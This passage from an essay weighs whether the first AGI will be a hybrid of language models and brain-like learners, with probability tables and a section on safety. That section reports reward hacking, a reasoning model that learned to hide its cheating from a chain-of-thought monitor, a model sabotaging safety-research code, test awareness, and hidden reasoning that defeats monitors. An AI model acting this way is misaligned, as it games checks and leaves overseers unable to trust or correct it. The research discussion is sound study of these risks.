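Greenblatt proposed a different mixture, in which the new algorithm is the base and human data is the addition. He argued that an early version of a brain-like learner would be weak, and that developers would compensate by combining it with language models or by training it on a great deal of imitation. The brain doesn't do this, but he thought a modified brain-like algorithm would probably perform better after 10²⁶ operations of imitating the best available data. That is about five times the compute that went into GPT-4, by the estimate Byrnes cites, and about 5,000 times what Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need in total.

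Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "Huh?", whereas a language model pretrained on Bob's sentence learns to produce it in the same situation. Byrnes asked Greenblatt to imagine a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever she heard Bob say, and expected it to hinder her learning. He doesn't object to Alice learning to predict what Bob would say, since she can then consult an imaginary Bob when she wants to.

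Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat, because training on random code repositories makes them better in many other contexts. He also thought that Byrnes was answering the wrong question, because it doesn't matter whether the brain's algorithm can use imitation data directly, as long as somebody can find a use for the data.

Both sides have some evidence, since R1-Zero needed its pretraining and AlphaGo's successor did better without human games. Imitation may well help a new kind of learner get started and later turn out to be unnecessary. In that case, the first impressive version would combine imitation with the new way of learning, and the best version would drop imitation.

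Byrnes could also reply that a mixture that does no better than a language model falls outside his claim. He claims only that little more research will be needed to reach superintelligence after the first new-paradigm AI that does things language models can't.

Greenblatt's disagreement is partly about odds. If AGI, by which he means here the full automation of AI research, arrives before 2035, he puts the chance that language models were the key paradigm at about 65%. He counts language models with a lot of reinforcement learning on top. He called the estimate poorly considered, though he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

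### Hassabis, LeCun and Sutskever

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an interview from Davos, Hassabis says he is sure that large foundation models will be "the key component of the final AGI systems". The only debate in his mind is whether they are a key component or the only one. If pushed, he would say that one or two more big innovations are needed, which leans slightly more toward needing them than the roughly even odds he has given elsewhere.

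His candidates are continual learning, better memory, better long-term planning, and a more efficient context window that stores only what is important, as he says the brain does. All but planning concern what a model remembers and for how long. He pointed to AlphaZero as some of the best past work on learning from scratch, and said the question was whether his company could combine such methods with foundation models. Ideally the model would change over time, but nobody has worked out how to do that yet.

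Hassabis and Byrnes mean the same things by their terms, so their disagreement is about the facts. Hassabis's term "foundation models" covers Gemini, which handles images and video as well as text. Byrnes writes in a footnote that he uses "LLM" for the same broad class, including post-training, tools and surrounding software. Both also set a high bar for AGI. Byrnes requires a system that could build a company without human help, and Hassabis requires one that could come up with general relativity or a new genre of art.

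Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AlphaGo is a hybrid system because it combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible moves. Byrnes used AlphaGo as an example of a new paradigm. He told Greenblatt that the coming paradigm will be to language models what AlphaGo was to earlier Go programs, though he called the analogy imperfect. The best of those earlier programs already used Monte Carlo tree search, and AlphaGo kept it, so even in Byrnes's example the new paradigm included a substantial part of the old one. Greenblatt argued that if the analogy holds, language models should be able to automate a good deal of human work before anything replaces them, because the Go programs before AlphaGo already played well.

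Hassabis summarises LeCun's position, described in the last section, as the view that language models are a dead end. But LeCun's side also mixes in language, which has a secondary role in VL-JEPA.

Ilya Sutskever is harder to place. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise much worse than people do. He also compared human emotions to a value function that evolution built in, which is close to Byrnes's account of the brain. But he declined to describe his idea for closing the gap, so it could either add to the language-model recipe or replace it.

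All of these people have a stake in the answer. Hassabis's company sells foundation models, LeCun and Sutskever have raised money to find something better, and Byrnes has spent years preparing for brain-like AGI. Hassabis's doubt is slightly stronger evidence than his certainty because it is less convenient for Google.

### Three shapes of hybrid

If a brain-like idea is needed and people combine it with a language model, the word "hybrid" could describe three quite different outcomes.

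One possibility is a language model with brain-like parts added. The pretrained network still supplies much of the ability, and the new parts supply, for example, lasting memory or an estimate of how well a plan is going. Hassabis and the basal ganglia modeller expect something like this, as did a commenter who had spent years in a laboratory that modelled the cortex. He agreed with Byrnes that progress from language models alone was stalling, but thought they could still reach AGI with memory systems and clever prompting around them. If they are right, "brain-like or language-model" is a false choice, because the first AGI would be a language model that also works partly on the brain's principles.

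Another possible outcome is a brain-like learner that draws on a language model's knowledge. It might read the same text that language models read, or ask a language model questions, as people do. The choice between brain-like and language-model AGI would still mostly be a real one. An accountant who consults Claude every day still learns with a human brain, and would go on learning if the service shut down. Similarly, Byrnes's AGI could use language models heavily and still be brain-like by his definition, since its learning algorithm and goals would not come from them.

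A learner that starts from a language model's trained weights and then continually changes them by brain-like rules is hard to classify. Whether it counts as an extended language model would depend on when someone asks, as with the removal test in the first section.

The remaining possibility, which the first section set apart, is that a language model invents its successor. That wouldn't make the successor a hybrid, just as using slide rules to design a jet engine doesn't make them part of the engine. People who call the choice false because language models will find the new paradigm are making a claim about how it will be discovered. They could be right, and Byrnes could still be right about what kind of system it will be.

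Which of the two would count as the first AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means the automation of AI research, language-model agents that could invent a better learning algorithm unaided would already qualify, so the first AGI would be a language model. They might fail Byrnes's standard, since inventing an algorithm is not the same as building and running a company. Hassabis would probably be impressed, because he asks for inventions like a new theory of learning.

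### When the choice stays real

Even when a hybrid is possible, someone may build a replacement first. One commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in mid-2025 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. If a stand-alone brain-like learner needs no more than that, thousands of groups could try to build one, and most would have no reason to involve a language model. Far fewer could combine such a learner with one of the strongest language models. Published weights have narrowed this gap, but a model as large as K3 is still expensive to run.

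The choice also remains real if the brain's parts work only as a set, or if its main algorithm makes pretraining redundant. Experiments haven't settled either question. Continual learning, so far the hardest part to add to language models, is probably the best place to look for an answer, because most people on both sides agree that it is missing. A pretrained model that kept improving for months as it worked, without losing its old skills, would be strong evidence for Hassabis's view.

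The two kinds of AGI would also learn new jobs differently, and this would be visible before anyone understood the algorithm. Byrnes says that people who expect AGI from language models describe a research project when asked how an AI would learn to run a restaurant. Developers, or other AIs, would collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Restaurant owners don't learn the trade that way. Byrnes points out that eight billion people share more or less one brain design, and any of them can start a new job and work out how to do it. He expects one AGI design to do the same.

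A commenter replied that this makes little difference if the research project is quick and cheap. He also thought people might learn better from such material if they could learn a skill once and share it with every copy of themselves. Byrnes accepted the first point but said that collecting the data is often slow, expensive or impossible. So the choice matters most for work that leaves few records and is hard to simulate, and much less for programming.

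The question also matters to anyone deciding what to study now. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them agree that the algorithms might change in important ways, but then answer other questions as if they won't. People can agree that "it will be a hybrid" in the same way. That forecast is reasonable, but a researcher who accepts it still has to decide whether to spend the next five years studying transformers or the hypothalamus.

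### Putting numbers on it

The hybrid argument concludes that the first AGI will *probably* be a hybrid, so it helps to see what that would take. Let p be the chance that AGI needs a major new idea, and g the chance that developers can graft that idea onto a language model. Then

- language model alone: 1 − p
- hybrid: p × g
- replacement: p × (1 − g)

With p = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These values of p and g are invented, and the table shows how the chances change with them.

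| New idea needed (p) | Can be grafted (g) | Language model alone | Hybrid | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

A hybrid is more likely than not only if p × g is above one half, so both p and g must be too. Someone who thinks it's a toss-up whether a new idea is needed can't reach that conclusion, however easy grafting is. If g is 0.6, p has to exceed 0.83. So anyone who thinks the first AGI will probably be a hybrid has to be fairly pessimistic about language models alone and fairly optimistic about adding to them. Hassabis comes close to this combination. Greenblatt gives language models 65%, which leaves at most 35% for everything else, so on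 his figures a hybrid is probably not the most likely outcome, unless you count a language model with a few additions as a hybrid.

The last two rows show a simplified version of the disagreement between Hassabis and Byrnes. Hassabis would choose a lower p. Two people can agree that there is a 90% chance that a new idea is needed, yet one can put the chance of a hybrid at 81% while the other puts the chance of a replacement at 81%. The ratio of the chance of a hybrid to the chance of a replacement is g to 1 − g whatever p is, so evidence about the limits of language models can't settle their disagreement.

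Developers have grafted most of the useful ideas of the past nine years onto transformers, but g is probably lower than that record suggests. Developers have already tried the ideas that fit easily into a transformer, so if AGI still needs a new idea, it is more likely than average to be one that doesn't fit. One reason for a higher estimate is that laboratories would spend far more on grafting an idea they knew to be essential than they spent on, say, a new activation function.

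Hassabis speaks of one or two breakthroughs. If AGI needs two, and each has an independent 0.6 chance of being compatible with a language model, the chance that both are is 0.36. If the chance that a language model alone is enough stays at 0.5, the chance of a hybrid falls further, to 0.18, and the chance of a replacement is 0.32.

A graft can also take over the system it was added to, as attention did. If a third of the successful grafts displaced the language model before the system reached AGI, the probability of a hybrid would fall from the original 0.3 to 0.2, and the probability of a replacement would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

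## What would a hybrid first AGI mean for safety?

A hybrid AGI would learn partly by imitating people and partly by trial and error, so its motives would depend on which method produced its abilities. A program that learns to write emails by predicting what people wrote will usually be polite, because most people are. One that learns by sending thousands of emails and repeating whatever gets a reply will be polite or threatening, depending on which gets replies.

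### Two sources of competence

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), says he knows only two explanations that work in practice for how an AI could found a company and run it for years. It could imitate skilled people, as he thinks language models mostly do, or it could choose actions for their expected results, as he thinks the brain does.

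He expects the second kind of AI to be ruthless unless its developers find a way to prevent it. An AI that searches for whatever achieves its goal will consider cruel options unless the goal excludes them. If the goal is to make the user happy, drugging the user by force would achieve it. A penalty for lying has a similar flaw. Developers can penalise only the lies they detect, so the AI may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. Transformer describes a milder example, in which OpenAI's early reinforcement learning agents were supposed to finish a boat race but drove in circles collecting points.

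Imitation works differently. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the 2025 companion to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines someone with no social instincts who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if he already wants some. If he saw Ahmed comfort a lost child, he would learn how to calm children but feel no urge to do it. A language model, by contrast, imitates what it trained on, so after many accounts of people comforting children it will write comforting things. The kindness in those accounts is mostly sincere, so Byrnes thinks it reasonable to take a language model's kindness more or less at face value.

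Adam Marblestone reaches a similar conclusion. He told Transformer that the values in a huge sample of human writing average out to something "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". He said an AI paradigm based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. He is comparing the risks of the two approaches, and Transformer adds that alignment, making AI pursue what people intend, is far from solved.

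People are the obvious counterexample to Byrnes's view, because he thinks their brains also work by reward and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. He answers that evolution gave them social instincts. He guesses that the genome specifies these instincts with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, which nobody has worked out. So he thinks a kind brain-like AGI is possible, but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

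A commenter objected that people also learn from surprising events, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a result. That is true, but learning from surprise mainly adds knowledge, and something else still has to decide how to use it.

### What rewards have done to language models

RLVR already adds some pursuit of results to imitation, so today's models are a mild test of the argument. Byrnes illustrates his expectations with three pie charts. These invented percentages follow the same pattern:

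| Behaviour | After pretraining | After training on human ratings | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, and stays nice | 57 | 95 | 80 |
| Nice until betrayal pays | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Incoherent or hostile | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Human ratings remove the third kind of behaviour, but the first two look the same to raters, so the ratio between them stays at 19 to 1. RLVR rewards success however the model achieves it, so the second kind becomes more common relative to the first. Byrnes says that developers accept this shift in exchange for competence, and that he doesn't know whether they could avoid it entirely.

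In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that software checked automatically. The model found ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. A second model that read its written reasoning caught 95% of the systematic cheating, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. The team then lowered the reward whenever the second model found bad intentions in the reasoning. The model eventually learned to keep cheating without writing down its intentions.

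Anthropic researchers reported a more worrying effect that November. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the cheating. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

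These numbers don't show how often ordinary models misbehave, because the researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and told the model how. When they changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The rewards were the same, so the difference must have come from what the model associated with cheating. In human writing, people who cheat against instructions are usually untrustworthy in other ways, unlike people who bend the rules with permission. The result suggests that imitating human writing still strongly affects what a language model learns from rewards. This is good news for a hybrid built on a language model, as long as its developers describe the task honestly.

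### Would the restraint last?

A language model with brain-like parts added would start with this human character. Byrnes doubts the character would last if the model kept rewriting its own knowledge for years, because he thinks only results could determine which changes to keep. He told Liron that selecting changes by results would dilute the original niceness. If the model instead kept whatever changes seemed right to it, he expects errors would build up and make it stupider.

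A commenter who leaned towards optimism suggested that developers could go on training the system's character while it learned. A simple formula shows what that might do. Let s(t) be the share of the system's dispositions that comes from human examples after t years, d the fraction that new learning replaces each year, and c the fraction of the new learning that consists of character training. If s starts at 1, then

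s(t) = c + (1 − c)(1 − d)ᵗ

With d = 0.2, the shares are:

| Character training, as a share of new learning | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 39% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 86% | 53% | 38% | 30% |

The human share disappears without continued training and settles at c with it, but nobody knows how large a share is enough. The formula also assumes that the old character doesn't influence the new learning. The same commenter thought it would, because people interpret their experiences through values they already have. Anthropic's result with the changed instructions supports this, but its main result shows that rewards can also corrupt a model's character. The commenter thought good character was more likely than not to survive, but was less sure about superintelligence.

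A brain-like learner that merely consults a language model would not inherit the model's character, so consulting a considerate model would not make a ruthless learner kind.

That arrangement could also combine the hazards of both parts. OpenAI's boats were harmless partly because they knew only about the race. An agent that pursued its goals as single-mindedly, but could draw on a language model's knowledge of persuasion, fraud and computer security, would have much more harmful options from the start. In Byrnes's example, a language model trained too hard against a reward model may just print "bean bean bean", but he expects a powerful learner with a flawed reward to find plans that work.

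Liron compares the pursuit of goals to a car's engine and the friendly character to its driver. Even if the combination is safe, someone could copy the engine and leave out the driver. A hybrid whose parts are easy to separate would make this easier, particularly if its developer published the weights.

### Reading its reasoning

Today's strongest models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and other software can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face if it had been running.

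Models with recurrent layers, such as Kimi K3, keep this chain of thought. The layers change how the network remembers earlier tokens, but the model still writes its reasoning as text and reads it back. An ordinary transformer also carries a lot of hidden information from token to token in its KV cache, and replacing some of that cache with a recurrent memory doesn't by itself let the model do more reasoning between one word and the next.

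The *AI 2027* scenario describes a bigger change, called neuralese. Instead of writing a word and reading it back, the model feeds its internal vectors back into its early layers. A written token carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536, though a network would use only some of them. The model could therefore reason for a long time without producing anything a person could read. Davies and Bearman say that research models can already reason in hidden states, but that no developer has confirmed using this design in a leading model.

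Looped models come somewhere in between. They run each token through the same layers several times, so they do more hidden computation per token, but they still write a chain of thought. Press reports said GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a looped design, but OpenAI hasn't definitively confirmed this. OpenAI did report "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and said Astra can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it says the reasoning remains legible and informative.

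Looping might explain Astra's decline, or Astra may be good enough to need fewer written steps. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the first explanation on Ouro, a small looped model with an adjustable number of loops. They included the correct answer in a question as the user's guess, told the model to hide that it was using the guess, and had another model check the reasoning for an admission.

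Their score allows for questions the model could have answered anyway. If it gets 80% right with the guess and 20% without, at least 60 of every 80 correct answers, or 75%, depend on the guess. If the monitor finds an admission in 45% of the correct answers, the score is 45/75, or 60%. These are the scores for the version with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
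| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The model's accuracy changed little on most tasks, and changes in accuracy didn't explain the drop. But the other five tasks showed no comparable decline, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The logic test had only 50 questions. The study therefore shows that extra loops can make hidden reasons harder to find in a small model, but it doesn't establish what caused Astra's decline.

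A model can also become harder to monitor without a change to its architecture, as OpenAI's cheating model did. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as a further cause. Those already known include graders that accidentally see the reasoning and the use of the same network to write both the reasoning and the answer. A hybrid trained more heavily on rewards would be exposed to these problems even if it never used neuralese.

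### Testing a system that keeps learning

Testing a model whose weights stay fixed is already difficult. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained the reasoning model o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and this accounted for part of the improvement.

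Continual learning adds another problem because, as Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1*, an AI might fail to understand something during a test but work it out later. A test for dangerous chemistry knowledge would then be poor evidence of what the same system knows six months later. The number of versions would also grow. If 10,000 customers each had a copy that updated every night, there would be 3.65 million versions a year.

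Automatic tests could check every update, but only for problems that someone had anticipated. Byrnes also doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise a stronger one by checking, say, one decision in a thousand. If the stronger AI has spent six months building a company, the supervisor would have to learn most of what the stronger AI knows to judge a single decision. The supervisor would change as it learned, so people might stop trusting it too.

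A hybrid could have a safety advantage over a pure brain-like learner. If its developers stored everything the system learned after release as a separate set of changes to its frozen weights, as low-rank adaptation does, they could compare the system with and without those changes and remove them to undo harmful learning. The advantage would shrink as more of the system's ability came from the changes, because removing them would then remove most of what customers were paying for.

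### Rules that count operations

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. If a company gradually added brain-like parts to one of the largest language models, the model would remain above both thresholds.

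Byrnes's estimate for a stand-alone brain-like AGI comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the Californian one. He thinks so many groups could train such a system that governments would gain only a little from knowing what the giant data centres were running.

Some hybrids would fall between these cases. Suppose a small group downloaded a language model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and used another 2 × 10²² to attach a new learning algorithm, adding 0.02% to the compute. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission can also designate models as risky for other reasons, but it would have to know that this one existed.

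A rule could instead depend on what a system does, such as whether its weights change after release or whether it reasons in hidden states. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers show qualified outsiders their models' raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture. They also want developers to publish measures of how readable and truthful the reasoning is, and of how much it helps a monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published only some of this. Such disclosure would probably reveal a gradual change at a large company, but it wouldn't cover a group that nobody was watching.

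Byrnes complains that public campaigns against AI also focus on language models, so researchers trying to replace those models can present their work as the safer alternative. He thinks regulation of small, openly published experiments is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

### Which research would carry over?

Byrnes told Liron that expertise in designing aeroplanes doesn't necessarily help anyone build better rockets. How far this applies to alignment research depends on how much of the language model survives. These are rough judgements:

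| Research | Gradual addition to language models | Sudden replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what happens inside transformers | Much of it carries over | Little carries over, unless the new system also uses transformers |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | Useful while models need to write their reasoning | There may be nothing to read |
| Training a model's character | Useful, but it has to withstand continual learning | There is no human-like character to start from |
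| Studying how systems exploit rewards | Useful | Useful, perhaps more so |
| Designing rewards that produce concern for people | Some use | Essential |

Gradual addition would also give researchers time to see a method fail on one version and repair it before the next. If Byrnes is right about replacement, the new kind of AI might go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence in two years or less, possibly within a single training run. Safety work would have to be ready while the new algorithm was still good only for toy demonstrations. He doesn't expect much help from the new AIs, because by the time they could do useful alignment research, they would find it easier to invent superintelligence.

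Extra researchers may be most needed on a scenario that isn't the most likely one. If replacement had a 20% chance, as in the last section's illustration, and fewer than 5% of people in the field were preparing for it, as Byrnes's guess implies, it would be getting less than a quarter of the attention proportional to its probability. Whether more people should work on it depends on how much they could achieve before the algorithm exists. Someone studying the brain's social instincts can learn from a working example, but can't yet test a reward function on the kind of system it is meant for.
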